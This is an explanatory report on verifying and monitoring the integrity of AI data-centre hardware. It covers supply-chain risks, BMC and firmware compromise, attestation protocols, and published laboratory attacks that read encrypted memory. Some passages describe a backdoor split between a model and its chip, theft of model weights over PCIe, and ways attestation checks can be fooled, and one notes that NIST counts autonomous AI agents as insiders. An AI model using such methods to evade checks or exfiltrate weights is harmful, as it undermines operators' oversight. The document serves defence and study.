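# Checking and Monitoring the Integrity of the Hardware That Runs AI Systems

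## The parts of an AI server and the ways they can be compromised

Companies train and run AI models on thousands of rack-mounted computers called servers. These servers do most of this work on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google makes its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A server has hardware integrity if it has the parts and firmware it is supposed to have, unaltered, and computes correctly. Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the device and controls it beneath the operating system.

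It is hard for an operator to confirm this state because other companies made nearly everything in the machine, and much of it is invisible from the operating system. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022), a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observed that organisations typically accept a delivered device as genuine without any technical check.

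### Inside one machine

The DGX B300 is a server that NVIDIA, the American designer of its GPUs, sells for AI work. It weighs 168 kilograms, draws 14.5 kilowatts and contains these parts, among others:

| Part | In the DGX B300 | What it does | What someone who altered it might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 8 B300 GPUs | Performs the model's arithmetic | Change results, copy the model or its users' data |
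| High-bandwidth memory | 288 GB for each GPU | Holds the model and its working values | Read or change those values |
| Central processing unit (CPU) | 2 Intel Xeon chips | Runs the operating system and feeds the GPUs | Control every program on the server |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | 1, on a replaceable module | Lets staff manage the server remotely | Change boot settings and load firmware |
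| Data processing unit (DPU) | 2 BlueField-3 cards | Carries storage and management traffic | Read that traffic and often the server's memory |
| Network card | 8 ConnectX-8 cards | Connects the GPUs to other servers | Read or change data on its way between servers |
| Storage drives and their controllers | 8 cache drives, 2 boot drives | Hold cached data and the operating system | Copy data, or plant code that runs at the next start |

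The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's board with its own processor and network port, and it works even when the rest of the machine is off. Staff use it to restart a server, open a remote keyboard and screen, or replace firmware without walking to the rack. An intruder who takes it over gets the same powers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's security researchers found in BMC firmware from American Megatrends, a supplier to much of the server industry. From the BMC, the researchers reached the server's operating system without a password. They could also switch off secure boot, the feature that refuses to start unsigned code. American Megatrends has since worked with them on fixes, but reinstalling the operating system still leaves the BMC untouched. InfoQ's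 *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that a shared management network connects thousands of these controllers in a GPU cluster, so one compromised BMC may open a route to other machines.

The DPU, a programmable network card that runs its own software, raises a similar worry because anyone who controls it can intercept everything the server reads from storage.

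Parts that few people think of as computers also run firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 separate firmware items for this server model, including those for the power supplies, the drives and four small programmable logic chips. Several belong to parts from other companies, such as Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron. An operator with 10,000 of these servers has at least 210,000 installed firmware versions to track. Each release changes some of the versions, so a server that differs from the current list may have been compromised or may simply have missed a recent update. Updating the main board's parts takes about an hour and 49 minutes one after another, or 35 minutes in parallel, and the server earns no revenue during that time.

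### Hashes, keys and signatures

Firmware is data, and cryptography offers good tools for checking data. Three terms recur in everything that follows.

A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

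A key is a long number that controls a cryptographic operation. Signing keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely.

A digital signature is a value computed from a file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

A manufacturer signs its firmware, and the server can refuse to run anything without a valid signature. The server can also record the hash of each piece of firmware as it loads, which is called a measurement. Engineers compare it with a reference value, the measurement that a genuine and approved component should give. A device can send its measurements to someone else in a signed report, which is called attestation. These checks depend on a root of trust, a small piece of hardware with a secret key and fixed code. Three of the 21 items on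 NVIDIA's list are firmware for root-of-trust chips, so these chips also need updates and checks.

A valid firmware signature shows only who approved the code. Approved code can still contain flaws, like the 18 BMC flaws, which were in the supplier's own unmodified firmware. The signature also provides no information about the circuits that run the firmware.

### From design to disposal

Those circuits begin with a design company. American firms took 46 percent of the world's chip-design revenue in 2022, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026), a staff memorandum on the semiconductor industry. NVIDIA and AMD are the main American designers of GPUs. They use design software from other companies, so outside companies influence the chip before it is made.

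Fabrication usually happens elsewhere. A factory prints hundreds of chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, in a process that can take a thousand steps or more. The Taiwanese company TSMC has 54 percent of the market for contract manufacturing of logic chips, the category that includes GPUs. Memory is made in different factories, and South Korea has 46 percent of world memory capacity and the United States 30 percent.

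Next, workers cut the chips from the wafer, test them and seal them in protective packages. AI accelerators also get their high-bandwidth memory at this stage, because it shares a package with the processor. According to the memorandum, China had 38 percent of the capacity for this stage in 2021, Taiwan had 19 percent and the United States had 5 percent. It also reports that virtually all American-made chips go to Taiwan for packaging, so a chip fabricated in Arizona may cross the Pacific twice before anyone installs it.

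The next stage is assembling boards and whole servers. NVIDIA (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on Vera Rubin, its newest generation of systems. The assemblers include Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro. A growing share of final assembly is in Mexico, where Taiwanese manufacturers have been expanding. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) put Mexico's server exports to the United States at $46.9 billion in the first five months of the year, just behind Taiwan's.

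Freight companies, warehouses and customs officers handle the finished server on its way to the data centre, and the buyer may not know who most of them are. On arrival, the operator's staff or contractors unpack it, cable it and load current firmware. In the DGX B300, the main board and the GPU tray slide out on rails and the BMC comes out as a module, which makes repairs quicker but would also let an attacker swap parts more quickly.

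A machine can leave its owner's control again when it needs repair. NVIDIA says that only it and its approved partners may service its restricted chips, according to TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*, but it cannot legally support those chips in China. Independent shops there repair them anyway, including by replacing fans and fixing circuit boards. One shop handles up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month and has a room for 256 servers to test them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). NVIDIA cannot vouch for what was done to a chip in one of these shops, though none of this implies that the shops tamper with chips.

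Disposal gets the least attention of any stage. A retired server may still hold data on its drives, and its accelerators may return to the market through a dealer who knows little about their past. Boyens and colleagues count decommissioning as part of a product's life for security purposes, and they use "provenance" to mean a device's whole history from creation to ownership, including changes to its parts.

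### Alteration, substitution and fault

According to Boyens and colleagues, a device has integrity if it is the genuine product and nobody has changed it without permission or in a way its owner did not expect. A machine can lack integrity in two ways. Someone may have deliberately altered it by changing a chip's circuits during design or manufacture (a hardware Trojan), adding a part or firmware to a finished device (an implant), or replacing its legitimate firmware. Or someone may have substituted a counterfeit for the real part, or a genuine but used or inferior chip under a false label. The motive for substitution is usually money, and the substituted part may work for a while.

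A genuine, unaltered chip can also compute incorrectly. Factories test every chip, but some defective ones get through. These may occasionally produce an incorrect result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. The defect is unintentional, and a machine containing such a chip would still meet NIST's 2022 definition. That definition is too lenient for AI work, because arithmetic errors during training harm a model whatever their cause. The definition of hardware integrity at the start of this section therefore includes correct computation.

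The distinction matters because each check misses different failures. Signatures and measurements can detect replaced firmware but not a defective multiplier. Running known calculations and comparing the answers will find many defective chips, but would miss a Trojan that waits for a rare trigger. A cryptographic identity can reveal a counterfeit, but is less useful for detecting that a genuine chip has already spent three years in another data centre. Sabotage and accident can also look identical from outside, so in a cluster where parts fail every day, one more wrong result is weak evidence of an attack.

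### Who would interfere, and for what

A dishonest factory, an honest factory that a state has infiltrated, or anyone who opens the crate in transit can compromise an AI server before it reaches its owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that most buyers need not worry about secret backdoors in chips, but that these backdoors matter a great deal in a data centre that rival governments must both trust. Both governments would have to trust every company in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, and it is unclear what would persuade them.

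An insider or technician is hard to catch because they are allowed in the room and their job includes opening servers and exchanging modules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes accelerator enclosures that show evidence of having been opened, and maintenance rules meant to stop a technician from passing off tampering as a repair. NIST's analysis now also counts autonomous AI agents with access to a data centre's systems as insiders.

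A customer who rents time on the same hardware can pose a threat without physical access to it. If the operator fails to clear a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data. Some providers rent out whole physical servers, known as bare metal, and a customer with that much control might leave altered firmware on the server for the next customer.

The owner of a server may have a reason to attack it when somebody else relies on it. A company that runs its model in a rented data centre wants protection from the centre's owner, and a government that has agreed to limits on AI development may have an incentive to falsify what its own chips report. Owners have unrestricted access to the machine and can spend as much time and equipment on an attack as their resources allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports one hardware security expert's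 view that researchers have broken every hardware security module (a device made specifically to guard keys) they have got their hands on. This is one interviewee's experience, not a survey, but it explains why defences against owners tend to aim to reveal tampering as well as prevent it.

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI server is the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to develop it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack called Hermes, in which an attacker with physical access recovers an entire neural network from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the server.

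An attacker might prefer to change a model's answers. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor split between a model and the chip that runs it, so inspecting the model alone finds nothing and the malicious behaviour appears only on the altered hardware. The scheme applies to small custom chips in edge devices and assumes that the manufacturer receives the customer's model in advance. The maker of a general-purpose data-centre GPU would rarely know that much about what its chips will run.

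Corrupting a training run takes less skill. Servers constantly exchange partial results during training, so a wrong value from one accelerator can enter the shared model. Unlike a crash, a subtle error may go unnoticed for weeks and then show up only as a model that is slightly worse than it should be, with no evidence linking it to a particular chip.

### What sets AI data centres apart

Much of this applies to any server. Banks and hospitals also face BMC flaws and persistent firmware compromises. The best official account of what differs for AI is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published as SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026, with comments open until 25 September. It compares AI data centres with high-performance computing systems, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, which are already much more specialised than ordinary data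 centres.

The most obvious difference is scale. New AI data centres are larger than the largest supercomputers, and at that size hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. One failed server can halt a weeks-long training run, so operators are under pressure to route around it and carry on. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that the same size and speed make it much harder to monitor the hardware and detect anomalies. Fast networks make tens of thousands of accelerators work, in effect, as one computer, so the integrity of a run depends on all of them.

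The hardware is also newer and more varied. Model developers and cloud companies increasingly design their own chips, and each kind needs its own firmware, tests and reference values. Guo and Tomlinson write in the draft that intense demand has shortened the innovation cycle and left a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain" in which states and other attackers may plant backdoors or prepare sabotage. This is a judgement about the opportunity for attacks, and they give no figures for it and cite no case of an altered accelerator.

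The threats Guo and Tomlinson list also include shared accelerators, insiders, silent data corruption and weaknesses in the accelerators themselves. They warn most strongly about firmware, which they call one of the most significant threats to an AI data centre because it runs with high privileges below the operating system and can survive the replacement of a disk. An attack on UEFI, the firmware that starts a server and loads its operating system, becomes feasible once someone has rented the bare machine or taken over its BMC. The draft suggests countering these threats with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated from the data centre's operators while the machine processes it. It formally excludes the supply chain and the people who work in the building, leaving them to a companion effort. Guo and Tomlinson also concede that established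 standards specific to AI data centre security do not yet exist.

The evidence is uneven on how likely these threats are and how well the defences work. Each of the following sections covers one kind of evidence, starting with the protocols a machine uses to report its identity and firmware.

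## How a machine proves its identity and its firmware

An operator learns little by asking a server whether its firmware is genuine, because altered firmware can return whatever answer its author chose. Attestation gives the job of reporting to a small, protected part of the device, which signs each report with a private key that the rest of the device cannot read. GPUs, network cards and server processors all follow roughly the same steps:

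1. During manufacture, the maker loads a random secret into the chip, or the chip generates one. The chip derives a pair of signing keys from the secret and keeps the private key inside.
2. The maker signs a certificate, a short file that ties the public key to this particular device.
3. Whenever the device starts, each stage of its code hashes the next stage before running it, and the device keeps the hashes.
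4. Someone who wants to check the device sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The device signs the nonce together with its hashes and returns them with its certificate.
5. The checker tests the certificate and the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with reference values.

Without the nonce, an intruder could record a good report, alter the firmware, and send the old report to anyone who asked. With the certificate, the checker doesn't need a list of every genuine chip, only the maker's public key, because a chain of signatures connects that key to each device.

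### Recording what the machine loaded

A server starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory runs first and loads the UEFI firmware. The firmware loads a program called a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Secure boot stops the boot sequence at the first bad signature, whereas measured boot records each stage's hash and lets the sequence continue. The two work well together because secure boot will accept an old release with a known flaw if the maker's signature on it is still valid, while measured boot leaves a record of exactly which release ran.

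*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose read-only code measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. A malicious bootloader could report a false hash for the kernel, but its own hash is recorded before it runs. The device has to store that hash where the bootloader cannot change it.

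Many servers store it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The industry body behind the TPM standard is the Trusted Computing Group. A TPM contains platform configuration registers (PCRs), and software cannot simply write a value into one. It can only "extend" the register:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. The register normally starts at zero when the machine restarts, and each stage adds one measurement, so one short value depends on everything loaded so far and the order in which it loaded.

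Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses three-digit values. Here, extending a register means multiplying its old value by 37, adding the measurement and keeping the last three digits. An attacker changes one byte of the UEFI firmware but leaves the bootloader and kernel unchanged. The firmware's measurement changes from 412 to 968.

| Stage | Measurement before | Register before | Measurement after | Register after |
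|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | 412 | 412 | 968 | 968 |
| Bootloader | 875 | 119 | 875 | 691 |
| Kernel | 230 | 633 | 230 | 797 |

Only one measurement changed, but every register value from that point on is different. In this toy version, an attacker could hide the change from the checker by using a kernel with the measurement 066, which would bring the altered machine's register back to 633. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, far too many for an attacker to restore the register value this way.

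A wrong final value shows that something changed but not what, so devices also keep a log of the individual measurements. The checker repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the signed register, the log is accurate, and the checker can see which measurement is unexpected.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

Small controllers, such as those in drives and network cards, often have no TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), known as DICE, is a standard for them. Each device has a unique device secret (UDS). At every reset the DICE code hashes the first piece of firmware and mixes that hash with the secret to produce a compound device identifier (CDI):

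`CDI = H(UDS || H(first firmware))`

It then locks the UDS until the next reset, erases any traces of it from memory, and passes the CDI to the firmware. Makers can use a keyed hash (HMAC) instead, which protects the UDS better.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats the operation for each later layer of software:

`CDI_next = KDF(CDI, H(next layer))`

A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. In Google's profile, the hash covers the layer's code, the configuration, the public keys that the device accepts for signed code, and whether the device is in normal, debug or recovery mode. Each layer must destroy or lock its own CDI before the next one starts.

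In the example above, the altered UEFI firmware would receive a different CDI from the original. The unchanged bootloader and kernel would also receive different CDIs, because each CDI depends on the one before. Unlike a PCR value, which is public and only describes the software, a CDI is secret, and each layer derives its signing keys from it. Altered firmware therefore cannot sign as the original firmware or unlock data that the device encrypted for the original. The checker never receives the CDIs, only a chain of certificates. The maker signs the certificate for the device's key, the device uses that key to sign the certificate for the firmware's key, and each later certificate contains the hash of the code it describes.

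Changing the key when the firmware changes helps after someone discovers a serious flaw. An intruder who exploited the flaw may have stolen the old firmware's key and could keep signing false reports with it. The patched firmware has a new key that the old firmware never held, and checkers can reject certificates that contain the old firmware's hash.

Ordinary updates also change the keys, which would make stored data unreadable after every patch. Google's profile therefore has an optional separate secret for encrypting data, derived only from inputs that rarely change, such as the set of trusted signing keys. This secret is useful only alongside secure boot, because it doesn't depend on the exact code.

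On complex chips, the maker can update the DICE code itself. By design, these updates do not show up in the CDI, and the Trusted Computing Group states that they "must be inherently trusted". Anyone who took over the maker's update process could therefore change the code that takes the first measurement without changing the device's apparent identity.

### Who checks whom

The RATS document gives names to the parties in an attestation, and most of the industry now uses them. The table applies them to a company that wants to run its model on a rented NVIDIA GPU.

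| Role | Job | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | NVIDIA, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and a policy | NVIDIA's attestation service, or another verifier |
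| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The company's server, which holds the key to the encrypted model |

Birkholz and colleagues list a similar use case, in which a service releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes the check.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport" model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that needs it. In the "background-check" model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model avoids contacting the verifier for every check, but the device could change after the result is issued.

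A server with eight GPUs and several network cards is what the document calls a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and one lead part collects it and sends it to the verifier. The verifier has to check every part, since one compromised card may be enough to expose the rest.

One company may fill several roles, as NVIDIA does here. This is convenient for a customer who trusts NVIDIA but doubts the data centre. A customer who doubts NVIDIA gains much less, because the company certifies the chip, publishes the expected hashes and often runs the comparison.

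### The exchange between devices

The parts inside a server need a common format for these requests. Most of the industry has settled on the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards group DMTF. The *SPDM Specification* reached version 1.4 in May 2025, with contributors from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google and Alibaba, among others. ISO/IEC published the collection of SPDM specifications as an international standard, *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

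One side, often the BMC or the host's software, acts as the requester, and the other acts as the responder. The requester requests the protocol versions and functions the responder supports, and the two agree on hash and signature algorithms. The requester then requests short hashes of the responder's certificates and can skip downloading certificates it already has, which saves time on the slow connections inside a server. Next it sends a challenge with a nonce, and the responder signs its answer, which shows that it holds the private key. The requester can then request measurements. Finally, the two can agree on session keys and encrypt later messages. The responder can check the requester's identity in the same way, so a GPU could refuse to communicate with an unknown host.

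The SPDM standard requires only the opening negotiation. Certificates, challenges, measurements and encrypted sessions are optional, and so is the signature on a measurement. A buyer who asks for "SPDM support" might get a device that reports its version and does very little else, so a purchase contract should list the functions it requires. DMTF also warns against trusting a device in "invasive debug mode", which can expose its keys or let someone modify its firmware.

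According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip, the BlueField-3 DPU and the ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 network cards all attest through SPDM. These include the DPU and the network cards in the DGX B300. They use version 1.1 of SPDM, which dates from 2020. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* lists commands for certificates, challenges and measurements but none for opening an encrypted session, so these devices can prove what firmware they loaded, but SPDM does not protect the traffic that follows. Their signatures use the P-384 elliptic curve, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Version 1.4 of SPDM supports alternatives.

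An operator can run the check remotely. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains how to request signed measurements from a BlueField card over Redfish, a web interface for managing servers. Each request includes a random 32-byte nonce.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values for these parts in a format called CoRIM so that customers can build their own verifiers. CoRIM was still at its tenth draft in early 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Without a shared format, the operator of a server with parts from a dozen makers has to write a separate comparison for each maker's files.

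### Checking an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA runs three online services for checking its GPUs. The Remote Attestation Service evaluates the evidence. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service supplies manifests, which are signed files of expected measurements. The OCSP Service reports whether a certificate has been revoked. Checking a GPU requires one manifest for its boot firmware, the vBIOS, and another for its driver.

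The driver collects the GPU's signed report and certificates, and the verifier returns a set of claims, each a named result that a customer's software can test. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 of them for each GPU in version 3. Among other things, they record whether:

- the signature on the report is valid and the nonce matches the one in the request;
- the GPU's certificates are valid, expired or revoked;
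- both manifests carry valid signatures and match the versions on the GPU;
- the measurements agree with the manifests;
- secure boot is on and the debug functions are off.

An optional claim in version 3 identifies the GPU's physical connections to NVIDIA's switches, which could help an operator confirm that a cluster is wired as planned.

The strictness of the check depends on the customer's rules. The verifier fetches the manifest for the version the GPU has, so an old release can still match its own manifest. A customer who wants to exclude a release with a known flaw should add a rule about version numbers rather than rely on the overall pass.

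The certificates also have to be kept valid over time. Intel (2026) gives a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the device certificates expire in 9999, but the certificate on the driver's manifest expires in December 2027. If nobody renews it, an unaltered GPU could start to fail its checks.

### Why the processor has to report too

A GPU receives its work from a CPU. If an intruder controls the CPU's operating system, they can read a user's prompt or copy a model before either reaches the GPU, and even a perfect GPU report would not reveal this. The GPU's report therefore usually comes with one from a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU, a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a shared server.

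Intel calls the combined check composite attestation. Software inside the protected virtual machine collects evidence about itself and evidence from the GPU's driver. Intel's service checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and returns a single signed result that covers both. The protected virtual machine and the GPU also exchange keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. Intel also offers a GPU-only check but warns that it is not a complete confidential computing solution.

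The arrangement depends on several services working at once. If NVIDIA's service is down or slow, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce may expire during a long delay. Intel can also run a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier, but that copy still needs reference manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. If a data centre required GPUs to pass a new check before every job, a fault at another company could leave healthy GPUs idle.

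### Checking a whole fleet

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) is one of the more detailed accounts of attestation in everyday use. It explains that Google's servers often contain several roots of trust, with one measuring what the main CPU started and another measuring the network card, so no single chip can attest to the whole machine.

Google creates a signed policy for each machine. When staff assemble or repair a server, Google's systems update a model of its parts. From that model and the list of software the server should run, they generate a policy that lists every root of trust, along with its unique identity, location in the machine, firmware version and the measurement it should report at each stage. Google stores the policy on the server it describes, so job schedulers can read it there instead of depending on a central database that might fail. An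 intruder who compromises the server cannot alter the policy without invalidating its signature. A serial number lets Google revoke old policies, so the intruder cannot reuse them.

Before sending work, the scheduler challenges each root of trust with a nonce. The BMC or another part of the server carries the messages, but it doesn't need to be trusted because it cannot forge the signatures. A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials and user data. A machine that fails gets no customer jobs, and an automatic system tries to reinstall its software.

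Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software releases, although some could be malicious. If failures rise during a release, the release stops automatically. Google does not publish how many machines fail or how many failures turn out to be attacks. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is weak evidence of an intruder.

False alarms are especially damaging in AI clusters. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that a machine-learning supercomputer with thousands of TPUs has almost no slack, and that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly rejected. It also notes that a verifier does nothing for security if it only writes results to a log nobody reads. Operators have to block machines that fail, and they will be willing to do so only if most failures are real. False alarms seem to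 me the main practical obstacle to strict attestation in large training clusters, and better cryptography would not remove that obstacle.

### Roots of trust and recovery

All of this depends on the root of trust, the chip that takes the first measurement and protects the key. For years, buyers could not examine the design of these chips. Google began shipping devices with roots of trust bought from other companies in 2009 and decided by 2014 that it needed its own. In 2018 it and several partners started OpenTitan, which publishes the circuit design, the tests and reference firmware. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton had started making production chips, first for Chromebooks and then for data centres. The chips support secure boot with a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

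Caliptra is a related open design that chip designers build into a larger processor, such as a CPU or GPU, whereas OpenTitan can be a separate chip on the board. A connection inside a chip would be harder for an attacker to tamper with than one between two chips. Caliptra measures the processor's first firmware and derives its keys with DICE. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA presented it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs.

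Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes and backdoors, but an open design does not prove that the factory followed it, and few buyers could check a finished chip against it.

A root of trust can also repair a machine. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by NIST as SP 800-193, sets out three aims: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover quickly and securely. In practice, a server accepts only signed updates, checks its stored firmware against a known good version, and restores a protected copy if the check fails. Attestation mainly helps with detection. Recovery matters because an operator with thousands of servers cannot send a technician to each one.

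### What a valid report proves

If a GPU's report passes every check, the recipient knows that someone with access to the private key signed it after the nonce was created, and that the maker certified the matching public key. If the key has never left the chip and the first code the chip runs is sound, the recipient also knows the hashes of the code that the device loaded when it last started. These hashes reveal whether the firmware has been replaced, which is the most practical way for an attacker to hide in a server, but the recipient needs other evidence to conclude anything more.

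Signatures and measurements cover only code and configuration, not the chip's circuits, so a chip with a hardware Trojan can run the genuine firmware and report the right hashes. If the Trojan is in the root of trust, it could leak the signing key or sign false measurements.

Google's policy would expose a missing or substituted root of trust, because the identities found would not match the expected list. An implant that quietly records signals on a circuit board could go undetected, because it has no certificate and no verifier sends it a challenge. Encrypting the connection limits what such an implant can read but does not reveal its presence.

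Most measurements describe code as it was when it loaded, so an intruder who exploits a bug in running firmware can alter it in memory without changing the boot measurements. SPDM 1.4 lets a device send a notice when a measurement changes, but the device must first measure itself again, possibly with code that the intruder now controls.

A nonce shows that a report is recent, but not where the device is. A dishonest host could pass the nonce to a genuine GPU in another building and return that GPU's answer as its own. This is why Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes. The key exchange between a GPU and a protected virtual machine helps by restricting the data to a device that holds the session key, but that device may still be in the wrong country. This limitation matters most for proposals to use attestation in treaties.

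Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign reports for hardware that does not exist, and researchers have forged reports in the laboratory. The maker could also certify a false device, or a factory could keep copies of the secrets it loads. In one enrolment method in Google's DICE profile, the chip combines an internal random number with an external one, so whoever supplies the external number does not know the final secret.

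The hashes may also match when the approved program is itself bad. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit or public code. If a government compelled a cloud company to install a compromised release, the company could approve its hash like any other. Publishing each release in a log that nobody can secretly edit would not stop this, but it would keep the company from hiding the release afterwards. The risk is greater where a cloud company makes its own accelerators, because the customer has no independent maker to vouch for them.

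### Checking the model as well

Attestation of a GPU normally covers its firmware and driver, not the model it runs. An operator can hash the model's weights, but usually does so on the CPU before copying them to the GPU. Someone with access to the GPU's memory or its connection could change the weights after they are hashed, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

Hashing on the CPU is also slow. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash algorithm. At four bytes per parameter, the model is 6.4 gigabytes, so a 100-gigabyte model would take nearly seven minutes at the same speed. Their system hashes models and data on the GPU as they load, and it can check a whole model or each layer separately.

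Spoczynski and Melara (2025), of Intel's research laboratory, propose a similar system in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. Both systems use a Merkle tree. The GPU divides the weights into pieces and hashes each one, then hashes those hashes together in groups until one value remains. This suits a GPU, which can hash many pieces at once. After a small update to the model, the GPU needs to recompute only the hashes of the changed pieces and the hashes above them in the tree.

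Spoczynski and Melara expect the time for a 100-gigabyte model to fall from minutes to seconds, but their estimates for the CPU are inconsistent. One is several minutes for 100 gigabytes. The other is 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. The time saved is therefore uncertain, but the security argument does not depend on it.

A GPU that hashes its own memory raises the original problem again, since compromised firmware could return the expected hash without reading the weights. Spoczynski and Melara acknowledge this. They list faster hashing as available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as dependent on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a protected virtual machine's boundary to devices such as GPUs. Until the GPU can attest to the code that does the hashing, the hash is useful for detecting corrupted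 or substituted model files but unreliable against an intruder who already controls the GPU.

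## Laboratory attacks on AI hardware

Attestation depends on a chip keeping its private key secret and on memory returning what the machine stored there. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke both assumptions on equipment that anyone can buy. Some of their attacks require someone to open the server, while others require only permission to run a program on it or a connection to its management network. Operators will find the second kind harder to rule out, because locks and guards don't stop a customer who can already use the server.

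### Reading encrypted memory

A TEE encrypts whatever the processor writes to memory, because the memory modules and the wires leading to them (the memory bus) are outside the processor. Three attacks from autumn 2025 tap those wires with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

All three attacks depend on a choice processor makers made to protect more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's older encryption for desktop processors covered at most 512 megabytes and could detect altered or outdated data. To cover up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up that detection and made the encryption deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, or encrypted text. AMD's server processors also use deterministic encryption.

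If a program stores either "approve" or "refuse" at one address, someone who has seen the ciphertext for each answer can read every later answer without learning the encryption key.

The cheapest attack is Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. KU Leuven put the cost of its interposer board at less than 50 euros. The attack works only on DDR4, an older type of server memory. The board behaves normally while the server starts, so the server passes its trust checks. Once a switch is flipped, the board redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then alter encrypted memory or restore old contents. Battering RAM gave the researchers unrestricted access to memory that should have been protected by Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE for single programs. It also broke the attestation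 feature of SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines, on fully patched systems.

Battering RAM needs only brief access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers the researchers had in mind were rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, police, and anyone who could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. A buyer could therefore receive a new server with a modified module already inside.

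WireTap, a passive attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer to record ciphertext. The researchers build a dictionary that translates the ciphertext back into data. With second-hand electronics, they extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Like Battering RAM, WireTap works on DDR4 memory.

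Chuang and colleagues then did the same on DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, also requires control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner always has but a visiting technician may not. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

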